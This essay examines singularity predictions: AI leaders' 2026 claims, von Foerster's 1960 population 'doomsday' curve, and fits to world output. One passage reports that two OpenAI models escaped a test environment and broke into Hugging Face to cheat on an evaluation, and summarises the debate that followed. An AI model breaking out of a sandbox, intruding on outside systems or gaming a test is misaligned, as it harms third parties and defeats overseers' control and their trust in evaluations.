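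An essay published by the Social Science Research Council concludes from such parallels that warnings about AI matter less for policy than as an expression of "repressed ancient anxieties". That doesn't follow, because someone who longs for eternal life may still have measured the price of computing correctly. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) also looks for a common pattern behind fears of technological doom, but accepts that each prediction has its own reasoning and needs a separate assessment. The resemblance to religion may explain why people accept weak arguments for the singularity, but it doesn't show that the arguments are weak.

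The charge of historicism comes closer to doing so. The philosopher Karl Popper used this word for the belief that history follows laws of development, and that discovering them allows people to prophesy the future with scientific authority. Perone's *The same old historicism, now on AI* applies the term to Kurzweil's exponential laws. Perone objects only to presenting the predictions as science, not to holding them as personal opinions. Moore's law shows the problem with treating such trends as laws. Nordmann notes that it held partly because chip makers adopted it as their plan and spent vast sums keeping to it. Unlike a law of nature, such a regularity lasts only as long as people keep paying for it.

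*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) distinguishes "strong transformationalists", who hold that AI will inevitably transform society, from "weak" ones, who hold that it probably will. Fisher and Severini count Kurzweil among the strong, since he traces his law of accelerating returns back to the Big Bang and has called the singularity humanity's "destiny". Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, avoids talk of cosmic purpose, but in their view he replaces it with a "reified metaphor" by writing about technology as if it were a single being with its own fate.

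The weak version is harder to criticise on these grounds. Fisher and Severini's main example is Bostrom, who makes the outcome conditional on current trends continuing and on superintelligence being feasible. His 2014 book used surveys of experts to estimate the timing. Fisher and Severini object that about 68 per cent of respondents came from conferences the pollsters had run, so the surveys may have passed on singularitarian assumptions in a more respectable form. They infer this influence from who took part rather than measuring it.

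Companies and states that expect somebody to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks, have reason to race to be first. Fisher and Severini's strongest point is that if AGI does become inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed that it was. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, also attacks the story of inevitability, arguing in a passage quoted by Slashdot's *Are Warnings of Superintelligence 'Inevitability' Masking a Grab for Power?* that people who accept it stop asking whether anyone should build AGI at all. This is a serious objection to the rhetoric, but it is hard to reconcile with the view that the singularity is only a figure of speech, because a prediction can come true if believing it causes companies to build what it predicts.

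### The declarations of 2026

In 2026, several prominent people said the singularity had begun or was close, and others denied it. If these claims were predictions or reports of fact, it should be possible to say what observation would show each one to be false.

| Speaker and date | Claim | Observation that would make it false |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, January and July | Humanity is in the singularity | None given |
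| Demis Hassabis, May | Humanity is in its foothills | None, on his own definition |
| Sam Altman, July | Humanity is in the singularity | None given |
| Nick Bostrom, July | People may cross the threshold without noticing | None available to the people crossing |
| Stuart Russell, July | It has not begun, and Altman does not believe it has | AI already doing a large share of AI research |
| Gary Marcus, July | It has not begun and will not this decade | Machines far beyond the best human experts before 2030 |
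| Patrick and John Collison, August | The world entered it on 1 January | None given |
| Jack Clark, October | It began this year | Scientists easily keeping pace with AI's results |

Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, chose his "foothills" phrase with care, and closed Google's annual developer conference with it after some debate among colleagues. In Semafor's *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about ‘singularity’*, he explains that for him "singularity" "means the era that we're in". On that definition the statement can hardly be wrong. He does offer a real test for AGI, reported in La Gaceta's *Cómo piensa Demis Hassabis*, which a model could plainly fail. The test is whether a model trained only on what people knew in 1901 can make the discoveries that Einstein published in 1905, such as special relativity. Marcus considers "foothills" safer than what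 Musk and Altman said, and it is, because it commits Hassabis to less.

In 2025, Altman wrote that humanity was already "past the event horizon", more than a year before he announced on a podcast that it was now in the singularity. In the same essay he wrote that the 2030s may not be wildly different in the most important ways but probably will be in other very important ways, and no decade could contradict both statements. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) notes in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* that the difficulty with a gradual singularity of this kind is that people can treat each new capability as one more sign that it has arrived.

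But Altman also predicted that 2026 would probably bring systems capable of novel insights, a claim that can be checked without deciding whether the singularity has begun. It has come true. Shivam reports that in July, Anthropic's Fable 5 model helped produce a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which mathematicians had been working on for decades. In October, according to Kahn, OpenAI released 722 AI-generated papers on more than 370 outstanding problems.

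A few days before Altman's podcast appeared, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to cheat on an evaluation. The author James Barrat took this as evidence that AI had slipped from human control, and agreed with Altman. Marcus replied that a human had launched the test without the usual safeguards, and that people can still switch such systems off. Brian Jackson of Info-Tech Research Group told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a singularity would also require the AI to set its own goals and sustain itself, whereas these models were pursuing a task that humans had assigned. All three knew that the models had escaped, but they disagreed about what counts as a singularity.

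Bostrom's comparison with a traveller who falls past the horizon without noticing is the most faithful to the physics. But an observer outside a black hole can see that no signal comes back, and a physicist can calculate where the horizon lies. Humanity has no outside observer and no theory that locates the threshold. In remarks that The Week reprints, Bostrom sees the "first stirrings" of self-improvement in AI but says that current systems cannot learn continually, so using one is like working with a brilliant recruit who is always on the first day of the job.

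The sceptics were more specific. Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, cited Altman's own remark, a month earlier, that AI might be doing a "significant fraction" of OpenAI's research only by March 2028. That gives a quantity and a date, though "significant" is somewhat vague. Marcus listed ten things that an AI equal to the best humans should be able to do, including, according to Live Science, writing an Oscar-quality screenplay and making a Nobel-worthy scientific discovery. In July he counted at most two that existing systems could do, but OpenAI's mathematical papers have appeared since, so the count needs redoing.

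By November, the claim had spread well beyond AI companies. Patrick and John Collison, who founded the payments company Stripe, told investors in August that the world had entered the singularity on 1 January and that they had been working on that basis since. Kahn reports in Fortune that they concede in their letter that the term is "fuzzy and perhaps overworked". Stripe's new sign-ups rose 50 per cent in a year, incorporations through its service for founding companies more than doubled, and the median new customer earned 50 per cent more than its counterpart a year earlier. These figures could have been lower, but the Collisons named no level below which they would withdraw the claim. A single year's jump also cannot show whether growth made a step change or simply continued to accelerate.

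Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, did better when he told the International Monetary Fund that the singularity had begun this year. He followed Vinge in defining it as the point where AI speeds up science so much that people struggle to keep up. Kahn notes that mathematicians may need months or years to work through OpenAI's proofs, which fits Clark's definition in one field. Kahn concludes that whether the singularity has begun "may be a matter of interpretation", but that the acceleration is beyond dispute. His first conclusion holds for most of the declarations in the table.

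### The claim without the image

The argument for an intelligence explosion does not depend on the word "singularity", so showing that the metaphor is poor does not refute it. Good described the intelligence explosion in 1965, before anyone had applied the astronomical metaphor to it, and Harris, in a summary of Thorstad's paper, also explains it without referring to black holes or infinity.

Outsiders can also check Altman's claim, at least in principle, by finding out whether an AI system has built its own successor unaided. Van Rooyen (2026) reports in *SA experts split on whether the singularity has begun* that two South African experts agree on how to test the claim but disagree on whether Altman is right.

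Critics of the metaphor also dispute this claim, but their objections treat the singularity as a prediction that may fail. Jones asks whether better tools can outpace harder problems. Kelly distinguishes minds that can imagine another intelligence but not build one, minds that can build an equal, and minds that can build a superior one able to continue the process. A chimpanzee is far cleverer than an ant but still cannot make a cleverer chimpanzee. People assume they belong to the last group, and Kelly thinks they may be wrong. The computer scientist Jon Crowcroft told Live Science that using tools to make better tools is as old as flint. If so, feedback is not new, and the dispute is about whether AI makes it much stronger.

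The image is still useful. Vinge's horizon draws attention to a source of ignorance other than missing data, which forecasters usually blame for their errors. The future may depend on the choices of minds more capable than the forecaster's. Bostrom's version is a warning against waiting for an unmistakable sign.

The black hole metaphor misleads in other ways. A black hole has one horizon, and whatever crosses it is entirely inside, but AI's abilities are so uneven that mathematicians may lose sight of what is coming in their field years before plumbers do. The metaphor also exaggerates how much would be hidden. Outsiders can measure even a black hole's mass, electric charge and spin, and someone who cannot guess what a superhuman machine will think can still expect it to need electricity. Kurzweil describes life after 2045 in some detail, which would be impossible if nobody could see past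 the threshold. Finally, no traveller can turn back after crossing an event horizon, whereas OpenAI was able to shut its models down after they had broken into Hugging Face.

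## The world population curve and its date of 13 November 2026

The finite-time singularity with the longest public record concerns world population. In November 1960, *Science* published a short paper by Heinz von Foerster, a physicist at the University of Illinois, and two of his students, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot. They gave an equation, estimates of its constants and the day it goes to infinity, so anyone can compare their curve with the population figures of the following 66 years.

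### The assumption and the fit

*Doomsday* (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960) starts with a population that has unlimited food and no predators. If births exceed deaths by a fixed percentage, it grows exponentially. Biologists usually assume instead that the growth rate falls as numbers rise, because crowded animals compete for food and are easier to catch. That gives an S-curve, which fits populations of fruit flies in milk bottles and bacteria in dishes reasonably well.

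The three thought that people might be different because they communicate. Animals that cannot communicate are playing a game in which one animal's gain is nearly always another's loss. People can form coalitions, and once a coalition includes everybody, the species is in effect a single player with nature as its only opponent. If each new member makes the coalition more effective, the growth rate rises with the population. The authors wrote the growth rate as

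a = a₀·N^(1/k)

where N is the number of people, and a₀ and k are constants to estimate from data. This is the general growth equation from the first section with B equal to 1/k. Its solution is

N = K/(t₀ − t)^k

where K depends on the other two constants and t₀ is the date of infinity, which the authors called "doomsday". The growth rate at any moment is k divided by the number of years left.

"Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" draws on 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, found in encyclopaedias, almanacs and official bulletins. It excludes any estimate that seemed to copy another, and leaves 1958 out of the calculation. A least-squares fit, which picks the constants with the smallest total squared error, gave t₀ as 2026.87 ± 5.50 years, K as (1.79 ± 0.14) × 10^11 and k as 0.990 ± 0.009. The root mean square deviation, a measure of the typical gap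 between curve and data, was about 7 per cent.

That is a close fit for three constants, since the curve rises about thirtyfold over the period. The paper notes that the gaps stayed small through several technological revolutions. It infers that people had always found ways to feed themselves and would do so for at least three more generations, so their descendants would not starve but would "be squeezed to death". In a playful aside, the paper also runs the curve backwards, which gives 200,000 people a million years ago but puts the first person about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed.

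Von Foerster chose the exact day as a joke. The figure of 2026.87, rounded to two decimal places, only narrows the date to three or four days in mid-November, and the error band runs from 2021 to 2032. He picked the 13th, a Friday, partly because it was his birthday, according to Ámbito's *Las predicciones apocalípticas tienen valor, incluso cuando se equivocan* (2026), a translation of a report in The Economist.

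### The quarrel in Science

The New York Times and Time covered the paper, and Walt Kelly used it in his comic strip Pogo. Mathematicians and demographers wrote to Science calling the paper "ridiculous" and "manifestly absurd", according to the historian Alan MacEachern in SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026). In March 1961, the journal printed several of these letters and a reply under the title *Doomsday* (Robertson, Bond and colleagues, 1961).

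The demographer Ansley Coale wrote that most of his colleagues took the theory as a joke and that it could not survive scrutiny. According to Sciencing's *How A 1960's Physicist Predicted The World Is Going To End*, the authors replied that births and deaths alone might explain the growth of fruit fly populations but not human ones. They added that if Coale was still confused, he should ask a physicist to help him with the equations.

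Some of the criticism was right. In January 2026 the formula requires the population to double in about five months, which is less than the nine months of a pregnancy. Its growth rate for the whole world already reaches 4 per cent a year in 2002, close to the fastest natural increase on record for any country. So the curve had to fail at least two decades before its date, even if nobody chose to have fewer children. As with the physicists' infinities, this shows that the equation has a limited range, but not how well it works inside that range.

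MacEachern's *Dr. Doom and the Housewife* uses von Foerster's archive to examine how seriously he meant the prediction. Von Foerster had trained as a stage magician and never admitted in print that he was performing. In an early draft, people were going to "choke" to death, which he changed to the funnier "squeezed" in the published version. He alone wrote the replies that *Science* credited to all three authors. He prepared a withering answer to one letter without realising that it was itself a joke, and had to rewrite his answer in a hurry when the editors told him. TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D.* (1960) said from the start that he "does not really believe" in an infinite population and was using the equation to get attention.

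In April 1962 the authors published another piece in Science, on "projections" and "forecasts" in population studies. A projection gives the population that will result if certain rates or trends continue. A forecast is a claim about what is most likely to happen, and the forecaster is responsible for choosing the right assumptions. The subtitle of the 1960 paper is a projection, since the population approaches infinity on the given date only if it keeps growing as it had for two thousand years.

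Read that way, the passing of 13 November 2026 does not refute the extrapolation, because the population did not keep growing in that manner. But this defence covers only part of the paper. The authors also wrote that they could "predict doomsday within approximately 10 years", and expressed considerable confidence that technology would keep pace. Their assumption that larger populations grow faster is an empirical claim, so later figures can contradict it whatever the authors call the extrapolation.

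"Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" ends with a proposal to halt population growth through a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism that would keep the population constant as a thermostat keeps temperature constant. A constant population needs as many births as deaths, and since nobody wanted shorter lives, births had to fall. In 1960 that meant cutting the birth rate by about half, to a little over two children per family. The paper does not choose a method. It lists suggestions already in circulation, including legislation, heavy taxes on larger families and space travel, the last with a joke that the travellers unfortunately could not be given a permit to return to Earth.

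MacEachern finds nothing in von Foerster's papers suggesting that he favoured coercion. MacEachern cites a letter from a woman in Nova Scotia, pregnant again in middle age, who wrote that women would soon solve the problem if the law allowed them to have only the children they wanted. Von Foerster replied that he agreed wholeheartedly, and he kept the letters for the rest of his life. However, TIME reported that he considered heavy taxes on families with more than two children a comparatively painless method, so he did not oppose all pressure.

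### The curve against the world after 1960

Population data since 1960 were not used to fit the formula, so they can test its assumption in a way that a good fit to older data could not. The table compares the formula with United Nations estimates and with a much simpler rule, in which the population grows from its actual 1960 size by 1.8 per cent a year, roughly its rate in the 1950s.

| Year | Formula of 1960 (billions) | Steady 1.8% growth from 1960 (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
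|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 3.9 | 4.1 |
| 1987 | 4.7 | 4.9 | 5.0 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 | 6.2 |
| 2011 | 11.6 | 7.5 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 27 | 8.7 | 7.9 |

For more than thirty years the world had more people than the formula gives. Umpleby's list of articles in *Papers on World Population* includes two checks from this period. In 1975 James Serrin asked in *Science* whether doomsday was on target and found the population ahead of the curve. In 1987 Stuart Umpleby reported that it was still ahead of schedule. Figures from the time, before later revisions, also show the excess. Keyfitz wrote in March 1977, in *Population of the World and Its Regions, 1975-2050*, that the population was just passing 4 billion, while the formula gives 3.7 billion for that year.

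The curve overtook the actual world population around 1994, about halfway between the paper's publication and its doomsday. Willms (2010), in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, found the population still slightly ahead of the curve at the halfway point, but no longer consistent with the model once he added data up to 2010. He proposed equations with a population ceiling instead. Even if doomsday is moved to 2032, the late end of the date's error band, the formula gives almost 15 billion people for 2020, nearly twice the actual number.

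The assumption behind the curve had failed much earlier. According to Quaker Earthcare Witness (2021), the population reached 3 billion in 1960, 4 billion in 1974, 5 billion in 1987 and 7 billion in 2011. The average growth rates between these dates can be compared with the formula's.

| Period | Actual growth per year | Growth per year in the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 to 1974 | 2.1% | 1.7% |
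| 1974 to 1987 | 1.7% | 2.2% |
| 1987 to 2011 | 1.4% | 3.9% |

Von Foerster and his colleagues assumed that the growth rate would rise with the population. Nobody could have known in 1960 that the rate would fall after that decade while the population kept rising. In *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026), the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Popular Science that von Foerster "got the picture right just as that picture ceased to be right", and that growth reached its all-time peak in the early 1960s.

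The failure took another thirty years to show up in the totals because the population was already 7 per cent above the formula in 1960, and rapid growth had widened the lead to about 14 per cent by 1974. Slower growth then gradually eliminated that lead. When Umpleby found the population still ahead in 1987, the lead was back to 7 per cent and shrinking. He and Serrin were right about the totals, but the growth rates would have shown them that the curve was failing.

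According to Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth's Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026), the economist Javier Birchenall writes in an October 2026 essay in Science that hyperbolic growth consistently beat demographers' conventional projections, which kept underestimating the population in the 1960s and 1970s. One cautious extrapolation in Frejka's *The Prospects for a Stationary World Population* (1973) had the population levelling off at about 8.4 billion by 2100. About 8.3 billion people are alive now, so the world should pass that figure within a couple of years.

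Beating those projections is not strong evidence for a hyperbola, though, because exponential growth at a steady 1.8 per cent beats the formula in every later row of the table. Part of the exponential's advantage is that it starts from the actual population in 1960. If the formula is scaled up by 7 per cent to match that population, the two do about equally well until 1987, and the exponential is far better from 2000 onwards. Any curve that kept growing would have done well against the demographers of the 1960s and 1970s, whether or not it had a singularity, because they expected growth to slow down too soon.

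### A refit from 10,000 BCE to 2023

Other physicists have found the same pattern in the historical data. In *Binary Population Growth Processes*, Fowler (1983) makes growth depend on the square of the population, which again gives a hyperbola. The most thorough recent analysis is *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (2025), by Victor Yakovenko of the University of Maryland. If the population is N = K/(T − t), then 1/N = (T − t)/K, so a plot of 1/N against time is a straight line that reaches zero at T. Yakovenko tests for this line in estimates that run from 4.5 million people in 10,000 BCE to 8.06 billion in 2023, and finds four phases.

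| Period | Type of growth | Result if it had continued |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 to 3000 BCE | Exponential, doubling about every 1,900 years | 0.2 billion people today |
| 3000 BCE to 1700 | Slowly superexponential | 0.8 billion people today, infinity in 3130 |
| 1700 to 2000 | Hyperbolic | Infinity in 2030 |
| Since 2000 | Slower than the hyperbola | A peak of 8.23 billion in 2030 |

The 2030 date is close to von Foerster's, but the fast hyperbola in Yakovenko's data covers only three centuries, whereas the 1960 paper had one law for two thousand years. Around 1693, the number of people added each year roughly quadrupled relative to the older trend. Extrapolating the older trend gives a date around 3130, which is hard to reconcile with the 1960 paper's remark that Charlemagne could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years. Birchenall gives an example of the opposite error, in which an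 observer in 200 BCE extrapolates from Neolithic trends and expects today's population by the year 1000.

The ancient population figures are also uncertain. For the year 1, the 1960 formula gives about 95 million people, while Yakovenko's fit to newer estimates gives about 190 million. If the data may be wrong by half, a typical error of 7 per cent is little evidence that a curve is accurate.

Even the modern hyperbola does not determine the date very precisely. Yakovenko reports that curves with singularities in 2040 or 2050 and slightly different exponents also fit the figures up to 2000 decently. He gets 2030 by adding the later figures and assuming a particular shape for the slowdown. *End of the world in 2026?*, an online guide to the model, gives a reasonable fit with doomsday around 2100 and an exponent of 1.17.

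Yakovenko attributes the change around 1693 to fossil fuels. From 1700 to 2000, atmospheric carbon dioxide rose in proportion to the population, by 17.7 parts per million for each extra billion people. This correlation does not show whether fuel allowed the population to grow, more people burned more fuel, or industry drove both. In Yakovenko's equations, population and fuel use each increase the other.

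He also offers an explanation for why the hyperbola ended. On a hyperbola, 1 divided by the growth rate equals the number of years left before the curve reaches infinity. He argues that growth cannot speed up any further once that time is about as short as a human life. This plausibly explains why the acceleration would stop, but not why the population would shrink soon afterwards. The shrinking comes from the formula he chose to replace the infinity, which makes the curve fall after 2030 as steeply as it rose before.

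Popular Science put the population at around 8.3 billion in October 2026, already above the maximum Yakovenko predicted for 2030, although the World Bank series he used runs slightly below the UN's. His curve then drops to 5.82 billion by 2062, a loss of about 75 million people a year. About 60 million people die each year at present, so unless that number rose, the population would fall more slowly than this even if nobody had any more children. Origo's *Két hét múlva világvége?* (2026) reports that the UN expects a peak of 10.3 billion in 2084. Yakovenko suspects that the UN will keep moving its peak closer, as it has in recent years, but his own date looks much too early.

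### Whether the warning defeated itself

If people believe a warning and act on it, they may prevent what it predicts. MacEachern thinks something like this happened. He writes in SciTechDaily that the population fell behind the curve because the world began to do what von Foerster and his colleagues recommended, and that the birth rate is now slightly less than half of what it was in 1960.

"Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" recommended halving the birth rate to bring births down to the level of deaths and stop population growth. The birth rate has since fallen by that much, but deaths per thousand people have also fallen by about half. The population therefore still grows by a little under 1 per cent a year and is now almost three times as large as when the paper was published.

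People with some influence read the paper, or at least cited it. Textbooks on genetics, ecology and demography repeated the equation into the 1980s, usually taking it at face value. In 1963 a witness from the chemical industry used it before a Canadian parliamentary committee to argue for pesticides, on the grounds that they would help feed the growing population. In 1971, by contrast, it was cited in an abortion case before the US Supreme Court to argue that the government had no compelling interest in a larger population.

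The timing is a serious problem for MacEachern's explanation, because growth rates peaked in the early 1960s, too soon for a paper from the end of 1960 to have had much effect. There are also good reasons for births to have fallen even without a warning. Origo notes that more children survived, contraception spread and people moved to cities.

The wider alarm about population is more likely than this one paper to have slowed growth. It included Paul Ehrlich's 1968 book *The Population Bomb*, and gave governments a reason to promote birth control. Some couples used contraception because of public campaigns and others would have wanted it anyway, so it belongs to both explanations. *Forecasting the Future?*, an essay in a Caltech magazine, argues that books and articles about overpopulation are a feedback process by which people regulate their numbers. That may be true of the literature as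 a whole, but the evidence supports at most a small effect for von Foerster's paper.

When a predicted disaster doesn't happen, we need evidence of what people did after the warning to tell whether it worked or was a false alarm. In November 2026, researchers, politicians and others met in Vienna for a "Doomsday Conference" to mark von Foerster's date, and they had better examples of warnings that worked. Ámbito reports that they discussed acid rain and the ozone layer, where warnings backed by growing evidence led to international limits on pollution, and the pandemic models that inspired lockdowns and so helped to keep their worst predictions from coming true.

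Newspapers marked the date too, but often misdescribed the unusual kind of growth in the paper. Origo and UA.News' *November 13 marked the date of humanity’s collapse predicted by von Foerster* both call it exponential, but exponential growth would not have given von Foerster a date. Birchenall's essay ends with a parody in which he extends Japan's population loss of 0.77 per cent a year to the whole world and concludes that the planet will be empty on 5 May 3108. Exponential decline has no natural end date either, and a steady loss at that rate would still leave about two million people by then.

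The Vienna meeting also discussed whether warnings can make matters worse, according to Hindustan Times' *Doomsday predictions have value, even if they're wrong* (2026). Some fear that frightening predictions about AI are helping to fulfil themselves, by persuading governments that powerful models would give them an advantage over their rivals and so strengthening the case for investing in them. Population growth depended on the decisions of hundreds of millions of couples, most of whom had never heard of von Foerster. Far fewer people decide how fast to develop AI, and most of them know the predictions well, so a warning about AI is more likely to change the outcome, for better or worse.

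## Fits to ten thousand years of world output

World population stopped accelerating in the 1960s, but world output can keep accelerating if each person produces more. Roodman also thinks gross world product (GWP) is a better measure than population of how much a society can innovate. Several researchers have therefore looked for a singularity in output. Governments began measuring output only in the twentieth century, so for earlier dates researchers multiply estimates of population and average income.

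### Estimating output without statistics

Nearly everyone starts with the income estimates of the economic historian Angus Maddison, which give a world average for the years 1, 1000, 1500, 1600, 1700, 1820 and a series of later dates. He used 1990 international dollars, which adjust for price differences between countries. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) finds only two attempts to estimate long-run world output that come close to best practice, Maddison's and that of the economist Brad DeLong.

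DeLong (1998) combined Maddison's incomes for 1820 to 1992 with population figures going back to one million BCE. According to Roodman's reconstruction, DeLong inferred incomes before 1820 from population growth, using the relationship between the two from the early nineteenth century to the Second World War. In that period, population grew about one percentage point a year faster for every extra $1,165 of average income. Roodman objects that people were escaping subsistence then, but not in the earlier millennia to which DeLong applied the relationship. Maddison's later estimates for some of the same dates differ from DeLong's. In DeLong's series, income rises from $404 in the year 1 to $494 in 1000 and $512 in 1500. In Maddison's, it falls from $467 to $453 and then rises to $566.

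Roodman's own series is simpler. He assumes that everyone in 10,000 BCE and earlier lived on $400 a year, Maddison's figure for bare subsistence. With 4 million people alive in 10,000 BCE, world output comes to $1.6 billion. Between Maddison's dates, he assumes that income per person rises and falls with population, which sometimes produces errors. His figure for world income per person falls slightly between 1300 and 1400, although historians think the Black Death made the surviving Europeans richer.

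On these figures, average income rose by only about 40 per cent between 10,000 BCE and 1500, while population rose about a hundredfold. A curve fitted to ancient output therefore mostly reflects ancient population, for which the figures are poor. The most widely used population figures for the years before 1900 come from a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. Roodman (2020) quotes their assurance that "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often" in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, a plain-language account of his study.

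Other published estimates rarely differ from one another by more than 30 per cent, but researchers have copied and adjusted each other's numbers for decades. A text on the Equitable Growth site warns that such agreement does not make the estimates correct. A database that climate modellers use puts the margin of error at 5 per cent for 1900, 25 per cent for 1700, 75 per cent for the year 1 and 100 per cent for 10,000 BCE. Errors in estimates for even earlier periods can go unnoticed. One calculation from 1984 gave a human population of 0.5 million for a date more than half a million years ago, but when Roodman multiplied the calculation's own figures for population density and inhabited area, he got 9.65 million.

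Most of the fits below use some form of the population series in the table. The figures up to the year 1000 come from the list in Jones's *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?* (1999), and the later ones come from DeLong.

| Period | Population at start and end (millions) | Average growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 to 5000 BCE | 4 to 5 | 0.004% |
| 5000 to 1000 BCE | 5 to 50 | 0.06% |
| 1000 BCE to 1 | 50 to 170 | 0.12% |
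| 1 to 1000 | 170 to 265 | 0.04% |
| 1000 to 1500 | 265 to 425 | 0.09% |
| 1500 to 1750 | 425 to 720 | 0.21% |
| 1750 to 1850 | 720 to 1,200 | 0.51% |
| 1850 to 1950 | 1,200 to 2,500 | 0.74% |

Growth was clearly much faster at the end than at the beginning, but it did not rise steadily. It was slower in the first millennium CE than in either of the two periods before it.

### Four fits and their dates

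The economist Michael Kremer, who assembled this population series, argued in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993) that more people produce more inventions, and that before modern times inventions mainly allowed more people to live. If so, the growth rate of population should be proportional to its level for most of history, meaning B = 1 in the general growth equation. Kremer tested how well the level of population explained its growth rate between each pair of neighbouring dates, whereas the 1960 population paper had fitted a curve to the totals. His estimates of B, as Roodman reports them, were 1.03 in one version and 1.22 in another that used the data up to 1960. Kremer generally held income per person constant, so in his model output follows the same curve as population.

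Such an estimate can depend heavily on a single row of the table. Between the second row and the last, the typical population rose about 110-fold and the growth rate about 13-fold, which gives a B of roughly 0.5. Starting from the first row instead gives a B of almost 0.9. This calculation is much cruder than Kremer's regression, but the regression uses the same ancient numbers.

Kremer has other evidence that depends less on growth rates in remote millennia. He compared four regions that had no technological contact with one another (Eurasia with Africa, the Americas, Australia, and Tasmania). He found that those with larger initial populations later had faster technical change and population growth. The ranking fits his theory, but four regions are a very small sample, and they differed in much besides population.

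The economist Robin Hanson used output data and found distinct phases where Kremer had found a continuous curve. His June 1998 announcement, *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson, 1998), described history as a sequence of exponential growth modes. The economy was then doubling every 15 years, and he thought that within about 50 years it might enter a mode with a doubling time between a month and four years. The later version, *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 2000), revised DeLong's prehistoric figures and extended the series to two million years. He found that it fit well with either a sum of four exponentials or a more flexible combination of three, which he called hunting, farming and industry.

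A sum of exponentials can look like accelerating growth even though each part grows at a constant rate. Suppose a farming economy of size 1,000 doubles every thousand years, and an industrial economy of size 1 inside it doubles every ten. At first the total grows by about 0.08 per cent a year. After 50 years it grows by about 0.3 per cent a year, after 100 years by 3.4 per cent and after 150 years by 6.7 per cent. The growth rate levels off just below 7 per cent, once industry makes up nearly the whole economy, but a hyperbola fitted to the first hundred years would predict infinite output at a finite date.

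Hanson found that each mode multiplied world output by a few hundred and grew about a hundred times as fast as the mode before. Dividing a 15-year doubling time by a hundred gives about 55 days for the next mode. His abstract says that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode within the next century, with a doubling time of days rather than years. The caution is justified because three modes contain only two transitions. The forecast doubling time also changed from a month or more to days within about two years, without any new transition to learn from, which shows that history constrains it only loosely.

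Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, date the end of the present era to 2052 ± 10 and say that both population and economic output point to it. They derived the date from population. A simple power-law curve fitted to the years 0 to 1998 gave 2078. They then added waves that get shorter as the singularity approaches, and the best fit moved to 2056, although a second solution gave 2079. They repeated the exercise on eight versions of the data, leaving out points at one end or the other, and took 2052 ± 10 from the results. The result for the version that stopped in 1970 differed noticeably from the rest.

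DeLong's series for world output has too few points and too much noise for Johansen and Sornette to estimate the date of a singularity from it directly. Instead they fixed the date at 2040, 2050 and 2060, and found that the curve fitted the data quite well each time. The output data are therefore compatible with their proposed date but do not single it out. They got 2053 from the Dow Jones share index, which is better measured, but only after discarding most of the fits because some of the constants were implausible.

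Johansen and Sornette treat the singularity as the sign of an abrupt change of regime and don't expect anything to become infinite. They regard the slowdown in population growth since 1970 as evidence that the change has begun. This makes their claim hard to test, because continued acceleration would have fit their curve, while the slowdown counts as the start of the transition.

The simplest fit to output is also the one that failed earliest. Nielsen (2016), in *Mathematical Analysis of the Historical Economic Growth*, fitted a straight line, which means B = 1, to the reciprocal of Maddison's world output, as Yakovenko later did for population. For the years 1000 to 1955 he got

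1/GWP = 0.01684 − 0.000008539·t

with output in billions of 1990 dollars and t as the calendar year. The right side reaches zero in 1972, where output would be infinite. The line gives $120 billion for the year 1000 and $770 billion for 1820, close to the $741 billion in Roodman's series. Maddison's figure for the year 1 is 77 per cent above it. Around 1955, when the line required growth of almost 6 per cent a year, the economy left it for a slower path that Nielsen describes as roughly exponential.

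Maddison has only five world estimates between 1000 and 1820, and many different histories could fit between them. That is too little evidence for Nielsen's conclusion that there was never a takeoff from stagnation and that the Industrial Revolution did not change the path of world output at all. The regional fits are another problem. The curve for the former Soviet Union goes to infinity in 1897, Eastern Europe's in 1915, Western Europe's in 1929 and Asia's in 2040. If every region had followed its own hyperbola, world output would have become infinite in 1897. But the countries of the later Soviet Union left their curve around 1870, and Western Europe left its own soon after 1900. The world line stayed straight for another half century only because growth elsewhere happened to make up the difference, which is hard to explain if a single law was at work.

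### Roodman's random shocks

All these curves leave out luck, or treat it as an error around a smooth line. In reality a plague or an early invention changes the size of the economy, which then affects growth for centuries. Roodman wanted a model in which it could. He wrote his paper in 2020, though he posted it to a public preprint server only in May 2026. Informally, his equation is

growth rate = s·y^B + δ + random shock

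In the first term, growth depends on size, as before. When the constant δ is negative, it represents steady losses, as tools wear out and people forget skills. The shocks arrive continuously, so modeling them requires stochastic calculus, which the mathematician Kiyosi Itô developed in the mid-twentieth century to add randomness to ordinary calculus. Each shock changes y, the level from which later growth proceeds. Roodman points out that Kremer's method cannot do this consistently, because it adds a separate error to each interval, whatever its length.

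The equation generates a range of possible histories from one starting point. Of twenty paths that Roodman simulates from 10,000 BCE, one reaches infinity by 3000 BCE and others have not reached it by 5000 CE. Actual output stays mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of ten thousand such paths. His preferred data run from 10,000 BCE to 2019, with one figure per decade after 1950, and give B = 0.55 with a standard error of 0.05. This estimate is about ten standard errors above zero, so he can reject exponential growth within this family of models. When the simulations start from actual output in 2019, half of the paths reach infinity by 2047, with a 95 per cent range of 16 years on either side.

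He also varied the data.

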